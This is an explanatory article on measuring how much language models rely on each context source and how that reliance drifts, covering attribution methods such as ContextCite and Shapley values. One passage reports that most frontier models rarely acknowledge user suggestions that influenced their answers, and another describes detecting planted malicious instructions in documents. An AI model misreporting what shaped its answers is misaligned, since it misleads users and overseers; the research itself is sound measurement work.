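# Measuring How Much a Language Model Relies on Each Source, and Whether That Reliance Drifts

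## What counts as a source, as reliance and as drift

A large language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A chat assistant is such a model, set to continue a conversation. The text it continues usually comes from several sources: a company's instructions, a person's questions, web pages added by a search program, and the model's own earlier replies. What the model learned in training is also a source. When two sources disagree, the answer depends on how much the model relies on each. Researchers measure this reliance by changing the text and comparing the answers, or by reading the numbers inside the model while it computes. They also check whether the reliance changes, or drifts, over a long conversation and from one release of a model to the next.

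### One stream of tokens

Software cuts the text from every source into tokens and gives them to the model as one sequence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes tokens as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the model has received or written so far in one session. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the layout for the company's openly released gpt-oss models, only special tokens and short headers separate the sources within that sequence. Each message opens with a special token and a header naming a role: system, developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool. A person's question is labeled "user", for example, and a weather service's reply is labeled with the tool's name. A second special token marks the start of the content and a third marks its end.

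These labels are coarse. Neither document has a role for retrieved documents, and the *Model Spec* describes the user role as, among other things, "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers may also send assistant messages that the model never wrote. But apart from the text's wording, the labels are the model's only evidence of where the text came from, and they do affect its output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong step from a model's own reasoning and presented it again, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the models openly rejected the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often under the most effective label than when it appeared as their own reasoning.

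Both OpenAI documents also rank the roles. A developer's instruction overrides a user's, and instructions in a tool's output have no authority by default. The ranking applies only to instructions, not to which source to believe about a fact. For example, a tool that reads the payroll database has no authority over the assistant, but its output may still be the best evidence of what someone earned.

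### From tokens to an answer

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the sequence so far. Software draws one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) write the probability of each token as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A document influences an answer by changing these probabilities.

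The calculation uses billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. Engineers also call them "weights", but this is unrelated to the weight of a source. The parameters contain no list of facts, but a model can still name the capital of France without being given any documents. Its parametric knowledge is what it can answer in this way. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context contradicts this knowledge. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London."

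The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. The model computes a share for each position it can draw on, with the shares adding up to one, and mixes in information in those proportions. By the last layer, the hidden state at the final position combines information from the context and the parameters, and the model converts it into next-token probabilities. A large attention share doesn't necessarily mean a large influence on the answer, because later layers can amplify or cancel what attention brought in.

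Researchers often compare influences using log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2, and 0.99 has 4.6. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is a step of about 0.4 in log-odds, while the smaller rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 is a step of about 1.7. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale, so it suits measuring how much each source contributed.

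### A deadline with three dates

Suppose an employer runs an assistant that answers questions about expenses. The developer message contains the current policy, which sets 31 March as the deadline for the year's claims. An employee writes that she believes the deadline is 30 April and asks the assistant to confirm it. The assistant searches the web and finds an old page on the company's site that gives the date as 15 April. The model's training is a fourth source, which is easy to overlook. From it, the model may associate such deadlines with the end of a quarter, and 31 March is the end of one.

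The assistant answers 31 March, which is correct. Its reliance on the policy document is how much its output would change if someone removed the document, altered it or attributed it to someone else. In an invented example, two assistants each give 31 March a probability of 0.80. Deleting the policy document from each context lowers the probability to 0.10 for the first assistant, a drop of 3.6 in log-odds, and to 0.75 for the second, a drop of 0.3. The second assistant got the date mostly from its training. If next year's policy moves the deadline to 28 February, the first will probably follow the change, and the second may well give the employee a date that is a month too late. Their original answers were the same, so a correct answer alone doesn't show how much an assistant relies on the document.

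Source weight compares such influences with one another. One way to calculate it is to divide each source's estimated effect on the output by the sum of all the estimated effects. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does this for four sources, so 25% is an equal share and a higher weight means the model relies on that source more than average.

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the deadline case on 27 models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, added a claim from a user, a document or both, and estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. The document had a larger effect than the user in 39 of 54 pairings of model and question set. The models' own knowledge accounted for 44% of the total effect on average, but the share was 77% for the GPT-4o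 family and 38% for the Llama family. The preference for documents almost disappeared when the claims were written to fit the particular question instead of just stating the answer.

### Four meanings of trust

"The assistant trusts the policy document" can mean that the assistant recognises the document as the best source, that the document affects its answer, that it reports having relied on the document, or that it gives the document the weight it deserves. An assistant can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

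Recognition is the easiest to test. The tester asks the assistant, in a separate request, which of the three sources is the most reliable on the date, and checks whether it names the policy document. This ability is called cue identification. To find out whether the feature that marks a source as reliable also affects the answer, the tester changes only that feature, for instance by swapping the dates of issue so that the web page is current and the policy is out of date. The resulting change in the answer is called cue influence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured both in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using sources with good and bad track records. Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's openly released models, identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records shifted its final choices by 0.0 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also recognised the better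 source, and swapping the records shifted its choices by 100 points.

The assistant's account of its own reliance can differ from its actual reliance. If it writes "according to the policy document", a reader will take the phrase as an account of where the date came from, but the phrase is also generated text and can be wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements by taking cases in which a model gave the answer a user had suggested, then asking the question four more times without the suggestion. The paper counted the suggestion as influential if the same answer came back at most once and as non-influential if it came back three or four times, and it excluded cases where the answer came back twice. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited the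 user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion was non-influential, so its acknowledgements are weak evidence of influence.

If the assistant had confirmed 30 April, its agreement would have been useful to the employee only if it would have given that date without hearing it from her. Checking whether a cited document supports the answer doesn't show whether the assistant would have done so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish attribution that finds text supporting a statement from attribution that finds the text that caused the model to produce it. The policy document fully supports the second assistant's answer of 31 March but had almost no part in producing it.

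The weight a source deserves depends on how reliable it is, whether it is independent of the other sources, and what the model already knows. The current policy, for example, deserves most of the weight on a question about the deadline it sets. If the web page and the employee's memory both go back to the same old newsletter, they should count as one source. Measuring a source's influence does not show how much weight it deserves. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached wrong answers to a source and varied the reliability that the prompt claimed for it. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which the source misled Google's Gemma rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while the rate for a Qwen model stayed between 26% and 28%. Gemma's increase is not proof of gullibility, because the stated reliability was evidence available to the model. The paper itself says that its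 results establish neither excessive deference nor optimal trust.

A model can also be wrong because it follows the context closely. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes cases in which a model faithfully repeated a joke from a forum thread and a claim from a satirical article, although it had the right answers in its parametric knowledge. The paper treats the choice between context and model as a Bayesian decision. The prior is how often retrieved pages are right in a given setting, and it is updated with any evidence that distinguishes the two sources in the particular case.

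### Two time scales of drift

Drift is a change in source weight over time that no change in the evidence or the assigned task explains. Suppose the employee asks about the deadline again after forty turns on other subjects, and this time the assistant answers 30 April. If she has since pasted in a notice from the finance department extending the deadline, the old policy should lose weight. If the developer has rewritten the instructions, the task has changed, which can also shift weights. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge, the share of that knowledge rose from 45.6% to 60.0%. If the employee has only repeated her claim without new evidence, the change is drift.

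Some changes within a session occur because the model has lost part of the conversation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long to process, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are gone. Once the policy document has dropped out of the context, it has no influence. This isn't drift, because the evidence available to the model has changed, though it looks the same as drift to the employee.

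Applications may also replace earlier turns with a summary, which is harder to classify because the answer can stay the same while the support behind it changes. For example, an ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees one head in two coin tosses predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does one who sees twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first observer's prediction rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the totals. They then added sixteen new tosses and used the change in each model's prediction to calculate how many new tosses would carry the same weight as the old evidence. The correct number is 64 in both forms, but the results ranged across models from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. Company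 policies are very different from coin tosses, but a monitor that compares only answers before and after a summary would miss a difference of this kind.

Drift between versions of a model has different causes from drift within a session. The parameters stay fixed during a session, so any change must come from the context or from chance in drawing tokens. A new version has new parameters, and a tester can run the old prompts through it unchanged. The full input may still differ, though, because OpenAI notes that it may insert system messages that developers don't know about.

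Training can change source weights. In the three-source experiments of Li and colleagues, the ratio of user influence to document influence in the Llama models fell from 1.19 before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to 0.85 after it. Zhang and colleagues gave the same scenarios to three successive releases of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. The effect of changing the order of the reports shrank from 43.7 percentage points to 28.1 and then to 8.2. The evidence and task stayed the same, so this change counts as drift, even though it looks like an improvement because order is a poor reason to prefer one report to another. On questions that a trusted record settled, all three versions scored between 99.7% and 100%, so a test made up only of such questions would not have detected the drift.

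## Removing parts of the context and measuring the effect

The most direct way to test whether the assistant relied on the policy document is to delete it and measure the effect on the answer. Researchers usually keep the original answer, 31 March, and compute its probability in the shortened context, because a newly generated answer could differ through random sampling alone. This method also detects changes too small to alter the wording.

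Cohen-Wang and colleagues named this problem context attribution in 2024 and gave it a formal definition. Suppose a model receives a query $Q$ and a context $C$ that consists of $n$ parts, $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, and writes a response $R$. A context attribution method is a function that gives each part a score, a real number, for how much it contributed to $R$. A part can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, and the paper mostly uses sentences. A list $v$ of zeros and ones describes a shortened context, with a 0 for each part left out and a 1 for each part kept. Most methods start from the probability of the original response in that context:

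$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v), Q)$$

To score one sentence of a long response, researchers treat the earlier sentences as given, which can hide the context's contribution. Suppose the context mentions someone's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence can be attributed to the context, but the second may not be attributed to any part of it, because the year now also appears in the response.

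### One part at a time

Leave-one-out removes each part in turn and puts it back before removing the next. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a part as the resulting drop in log-probability:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

If deleting a sentence halves the probability of the response, the sentence scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0, and a negative score means the response became more likely without the sentence.

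The method needs $n + 1$ runs of the model, one with the full context and one with each of the $n$ parts removed. If each part is a sentence, this can take hundreds of runs. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. A drop in probability may then come from this change in meaning as well as from the missing information.

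### Random subsets and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed, needs far fewer runs. It removes about half of the parts at once, at random, and uses regression to work out what each part contributed. In each run, every part has a probability of 1/2 of staying in the context, independently of the others. The model computes the probability of the original response, and ContextCite converts it to log-odds. After a few dozen runs, the regression looks for a constant $b$ and coefficients $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ that satisfy

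$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \cdots + w_n v_n$$

as closely as possible. The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of part $i$.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 runs. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. This works when only a few parts matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect. The measurements fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two being present or absent, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

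The number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of parts that affect the response and $n$ is the total number of parts. It therefore rises slowly with the length of the document and much faster with the number of parts the answer draws on. With 32 runs, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the response. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs work for every sentence of the response. Scores for single words were less accurate than scores for sentences, perhaps because more words than sentences affect the response and words depend more on one another.

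ContextCite can also find hidden instructions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases. In one exception, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake that contained a planted string of characters. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the string was absent, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause of the refusal.

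### Averaging over every combination

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Applied to a context, it starts with no parts and adds them one at a time in random order. Each part gets credit for the change in probability when it arrives, and its score is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

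Here $N$ is the set of all parts and $S$ is the set already present. The scores always add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one, whereas leave-one-out scores generally do not.

An exact calculation for $n$ parts requires running the model on every subset, or $2^n$ runs. Ten paragraphs need 1,024 runs, and 42 sentences, the average in the question set HotpotQA, need about 4.4 trillion, so researchers estimate the values instead. Kernel SHAP, a common estimator, fits a linear model to random subsets as ContextCite does, but gives more weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty. With ten parts, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two, ContextCite, which weights subsets equally, identified more influential sentences, especially when runs were few.

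### Cheaper ways to get a score

Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT to compute or approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation. Two contexts with the same opening need the same calculations up to the point where they differ, so AttriBoT stores and reuses these calculations, which roughly halves the work without changing the scores. It can also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the highest-scoring paragraphs. This shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97.

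A smaller model from the same family can also stand in for the large one. It scores the large model's response, and the large model can then recheck the top-ranked parts of the context. Keeping the top half of the parts retained 90% of the important ones. In the best case, the combined shortcuts were more than 300 times faster than leave-one-out and took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the response. However, a smaller model may have less parametric knowledge, so it may depend on a document that the large model doesn't need.

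Using attention shares should take even less extra computation, since the model computes them anyway. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own shares. Averaging the shares over all heads worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry show why an average can mislead. In their example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest of several field goals in a report of a football game. One head attended to the distances of the goals, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

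Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and scores each part by a weighted sum of the attention it received:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}(s_i)_{\ell h}$$

AT2 learns the coefficients by removing random parts of a set of training examples and adjusting $\theta$ until the scores predict the effects of the removals. It then needs no further removals for new responses, yet it performed about as well as methods that repeat them for every response. The coefficients are specific to one model, so a new release needs its own training before it can be compared with the old one.

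None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer one for leave-one-out scores, under an assumption they call stability. They replace deletion with a gradual reduction: $w_i = 0$ leaves token $i$ in place, $w_i = 1$ removes it, and values in between suppress it partly. The measured quantity, such as the log-probability of the response, then becomes a smooth function $\phi(w)$ that one can expand as a Taylor series around the full context. The first-order terms describe tokens separately, the second-order terms include the interactions of pairs, and so on. Stability means that the terms shrink quickly as their order $r$ rises. If $T^{(r)}$ holds the coefficients of order $r$, then for every $B > 0$

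$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients and $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the context.

If this holds, the algorithm can ignore all terms beyond an order of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. It computes the first-order terms exactly. For higher-order terms, it takes derivatives in random directions, called sketches, and combines them into an estimate for each token. It directly tests tokens whose estimates are especially uncertain. In total, it calls the model at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ times. For an error of 0.01, this expression is about 215, regardless of context length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant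 factor.

The guarantee depends on the method used to partly suppress a token, and no method is standard. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask the token's attention scores and note that other choices may not be stable. In their experiments, the coefficients of Llama-3.2-1B shrank as the assumption requires, but the model is very small and the task was simple retrieval.

| Method | Cost for one response with $n$ parts |
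|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ runs |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs in the main experiments |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ runs |
| AttriBoT | less than 1/300 of the time of leave-one-out, at best |
| AT2 | no removal runs, after a training phase |
| Sketching | a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls, each with derivatives |

### Two tests of the scores

There is no list of true scores against which to check these methods, so researchers check whether the scores predict the effects of removal. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ parts with the highest scores, typically one, three or five, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls:

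$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without its top } k \text{ parts}, Q)$$

A larger drop means that the method found more influential parts. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, also tests the parts further down the ranking. It removes several random subsets, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the parts that remain, and compares the predictions with the measured probabilities:

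$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1), \ldots, \hat f(v_m)\}\big)$$

The function $\hat f$ is the sum of the remaining scores, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order.

ContextCite scores well on the LDS, with values between 0.77 and 0.97 across three models and three datasets in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026). TokenShapley, which compares hidden states instead of removing text, scored only 0.11 to 0.56. But the LDS and the top-$k$ drop each favor methods that resemble them. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals, which the LDS also uses to test them. For $k = 1$, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-$k$ drop, because leave-one-out picks the part whose removal has the largest effect. With Qwen3-8B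 on TyDi QA, AttriBoT had the larger top-1 drop (99.75 against 61.66 for ContextCite), while ContextCite had the slightly higher LDS (0.96 against 0.94).

### When two documents state the same answer

Suppose documents A and B both state the answer to a question. The model gives that answer a probability of 0.90 with both documents, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.10 with neither. If we use differences in probability as scores to keep the arithmetic simple, leave-one-out gives each document 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. These scores make the documents look unimportant, even though removing both lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10.

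A's Shapley value is much higher, at 0.40. This is the average of its gains in the two possible orders. Adding A first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, a gain of 0.78, while adding it second raises the probability by only 0.02. B has the same Shapley value, and the two values sum to 0.80, the full gain from adding both.

It's tempting to conclude that 0.40 is the right answer and 0.02 is a mistake, but the two numbers answer different questions. If someone wants to know whether deleting document A would change the response, 0.02 is correct. The Shapley value also leaves out something important, which becomes clear when the same calculation is applied to two other invented cases:

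| What A and B contain | Neither | Either one | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Separate evidence for the answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half of the necessary information each | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The Shapley value is 0.40 in every row, even though either document is enough in the top row and both are necessary in the bottom row. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to remove the documents both separately and together. If removing either document alone causes almost no drop but removing both causes a drop of 0.80, the documents are redundant.

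ContextCite sometimes removes both copies in the same run, so it doesn't miss them entirely. With two documents, an unpenalized linear fit to the four probabilities also gives each one 0.40. But it fits poorly, predicting an impossible probability of 1.09 with both documents and 0.29 with neither. The linear fit does worse with more copies. If any one of five documents is enough to raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, each has a Shapley value of 0.16, but the linear fit gives each only 0.05. This is because a document makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one run out of sixteen. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear model would fail on repeated information, and they advise users to hold back a few runs to check its predictions.

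The usual tests don't help much here. In the example with A and B, the LDS is a perfect 1 for both leave-one-out and the Shapley values, although one set of scores is twenty times as large as the other. The LDS is a rank correlation, so it measures only order, and both sets put the four possible contexts in the right order. The top-1 drop is equally uninformative because removing either document has almost no effect.

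A guarantee of accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The simplest function that fits the example is $f = 0.90 - 0.02\,w_A - 0.02\,w_B - 0.76\,w_A w_B$, where $w_A$ or $w_B$ is 1 when that document is removed. Nearly all of the effect of removing both documents comes from the last term, which is zero unless both are missing. The sketching algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores, so it would correctly return about 0.02 for each document.

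Real documents often state the same fact more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long reports, papers and slide decks for second copies of the facts needed to answer a set of questions. They found a copy outside the officially marked location for 19.5% of questions in their main sample and for 54% of questions about financial reports. Typically, a number appears in both a chart and the text. A language model did the labeling, and two human reviewers who checked part of it found that it had missed more copies than it had wrongly reported, so the true rate is probably higher.

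They then covered the marked location with a gray box and asked four models the questions again. When a copy remained elsewhere in the input, 76 to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20 to 53% did. In 41 to 56% of cases, the answer stayed correct when only the marked location was covered but not when every known copy was, so the usual single-location test would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, and in two of the models too many answers stayed correct even when the fact was supposed to appear in only one place, but the pattern was the same in all four.

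ContextCite split the credit among copies roughly as expected from the arithmetic. With a copy present, the marked passage received about a third of the score that a passage without copies received, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies. Adding up the scores of matching passages would therefore recover most of the lost credit, if the matches can be found. An automatic search by Yuan and colleagues found only about half of the pages with copies. Even with a perfect search, if A and B state the same fact, no pattern of removals can show which of them the model used.

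Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, are worried about the opposite error. If every copy receives credit, a reader may think that several independent sources supported the answer. Their method, RISE, scores each part by how much information it adds about the model's output for someone who already has all the other parts:

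$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

In this formula, $I$ is conditional mutual information, $\hat{T}$ is the output and $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the context. RISE then divides each value by the sum of all of them. If one source is an exact copy of another, neither adds information to the other, so both score zero, and nothing in the formula favors the one that comes first. Yet in the paper's own illustration, two people give the same directions to a café, and the first gets the credit while the second gets almost none.

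RISE therefore prevents a false impression of agreement, but it doesn't restore the credit that leave-one-out loses. In a test with GPT-2 on 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures. This matters when tracking scores over time, because if a search program starts to return the expenses policy twice, the policy's score under either method could fall almost to zero while the assistant keeps giving the same answer for the same reason.

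### When the model already knows the text

A document can also be redundant with the parameters. In the deadline example, deleting the policy document lowered the second assistant's probability for 31 March only from 0.80 to 0.75. Suppose the context also contains the canteen's lunch menu, and deleting that changes nothing. Both scores are close to zero, the menu's because it is irrelevant to the question and the policy's because the parameters also contain the answer. The arithmetic is the same as for documents A and B, except that the tester can't delete the copy in the parameters.

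To study this, Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning them (briefly continuing their training) on a collection of cybersecurity texts. With no documents in the context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers then assembled six relevant passages for each of 1,987 questions. Three came from the fine-tuning texts, and three came from texts they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

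They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM on these two models and on the larger Qwen3-32B. TracLLM searches long contexts by repeatedly splitting them in half. It also measures what a part does when it is the only one in the context, which would give documents A and B a score of 0.78 each in the earlier example. The comparison uses four metrics:

- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) measures whether the $k$ highest-scoring passages are useful to the model before fine-tuning. One component is the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model sees only these passages, and the other is the share it loses when they are missing. BCS is the geometric mean of the two.
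- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares the ranking of the passages before fine-tuning with the ranking after it. Identical rankings score 1, and the top places count most.
- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so it is high only if both are.
- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly sorts into already learned and new. Guessing gives 0.5. This test uses only questions that the model could answer without documents after fine-tuning but not before.

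TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine combinations of model and $k$, with a maximum of 0.70. The rankings changed a great deal after fine-tuning, however:

| CAC | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

As a result, APS never rose above 0.48. After fine-tuning, the scores of the three methods that use the response's log-probability shifted lower, as expected if the models needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, but its rankings weren't much more consistent.

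Trinh and colleagues regard a low CAC as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But if reliance means how much the output would change without the passage, then reliance did fall, and a good method should detect the drop. Several of the results are also barely above chance, since two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3 on this metric. If the only change had been that learned passages lost influence, the new passages should have kept their order and the overlap should have been higher. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from noise or from other effects of fine-tuning.

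The SSP results are easier to interpret. The best value was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, and the rest were also close to 0.5. None of the methods was designed to sort passages this way, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to turn scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage with a below-average share of the total score counted as already learned, so an irrelevant passage would get the same label. On the two smaller models, a better threshold wouldn't have helped, because the scores didn't separate the groups at any threshold. The test is also limited because a short round of fine-tuning may not store knowledge in the same way as the original training.

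The top-$k$ drop and the LDS can't reveal this problem, because they also remove text and measure the effect on the same model. A method that gives the policy document a score near zero predicts that deleting it will change very little. This prediction is correct, so the method scores well on both tests, even though neither can show why so little changed.

Another run, with no documents at all, can help show why a deletion had little effect. If the model still gives the answer a probability of 0.88, it probably learned the answer in training. If the probability falls to 0.10 although no single deletion had much effect, the documents are redundant with one another. But this run removes all the documents at once, so it can't show whether the answer came from the policy or the lunch menu. To test the policy separately, the tester can change its date to 28 February. If the answer changes too,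 the policy can influence it, but this test measures which source prevails when they conflict, not how much the model relied on the policy when they agreed. Another approach is to train a probe on the model's internal states to tell whether an answer came from the context or from parametric knowledge.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between releases. If the training data for a new release include the expenses policy, the document's score will drop, even if the new model would follow a revised policy as readily as the old model would.

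## Changing who said it and measuring the shift

Deleting the old web page from the assistant's context removes both the page's name and the date of 15 April. If the answer changes, the tester can't tell whether the assistant relied on the page because of where it came from or only because it contained a date. To separate the two, researchers keep the claim and change the name attached to it. For example, one prompt attributes the 15 April deadline to the finance department, and another attributes it to an anonymous forum post. Any difference between the answers beyond chance comes from the name. Chen and colleagues did the same with role labels.

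The two prompts have to match in everything else. If one source also writes in a more official style, the effect of the style would be mistaken for the effect of the source. Many models favor whichever document comes first, or whichever comes last, so the tester runs both orders. A version without any names provides a baseline. If the assistant gives 15 April a probability of 0.60 when nobody is named and 0.65 when the finance department is named, the name added very little. Asking about invented people and places also helps, because a model that knows the true answer may give it whichever source is named, and the test would mostly measure parametric knowledge.

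### How far advice moves an estimate

Psychologists use a similar design to study how people take advice. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

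In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The guess moved 50 km of the 100 km gap, so the weight is 0.5. If the same advice from a different advisor had moved the guess only to 430 km, the weight would have been 0.3, and the difference of 0.2 would be the effect of the advisor's identity.

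*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no difference.

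These percentages also imply how reliable participants thought the advisors were relative to themselves. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) converts a weight $w$ into the ratio $w/(1-w)$, the advisor's perceived precision relative to that of the participant's own first estimate. A weight of 0.48 gives a ratio of about 0.9, and a weight of 0.32 gives about 0.5. If people combine estimates by averaging, participants treated the better advisors as nearly as precise as themselves and the worse ones as about half as precise.

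The formula becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess. If the first guess is 400 km and the advice is 402 km, a final answer of 405 km gives a weight of 2.5 and a final answer of 398 km gives −1, although both changes are tiny. This matters for language models because random sampling alone can move a repeated estimate by a few kilometers. If the advice equals the first guess, the weight is undefined, and *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* replaced all values above 1 with 1, a common practice. It also took absolute values of the numerator and denominator, so moving 50 km away from the advice counts the same as moving 50 km toward it.

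Human studies typically report a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, but *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that the mean doesn't show whether people average their own estimate with the advice. It could come from participants who all move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from a group in which 30% adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it. The same applies to repeated runs of a model.

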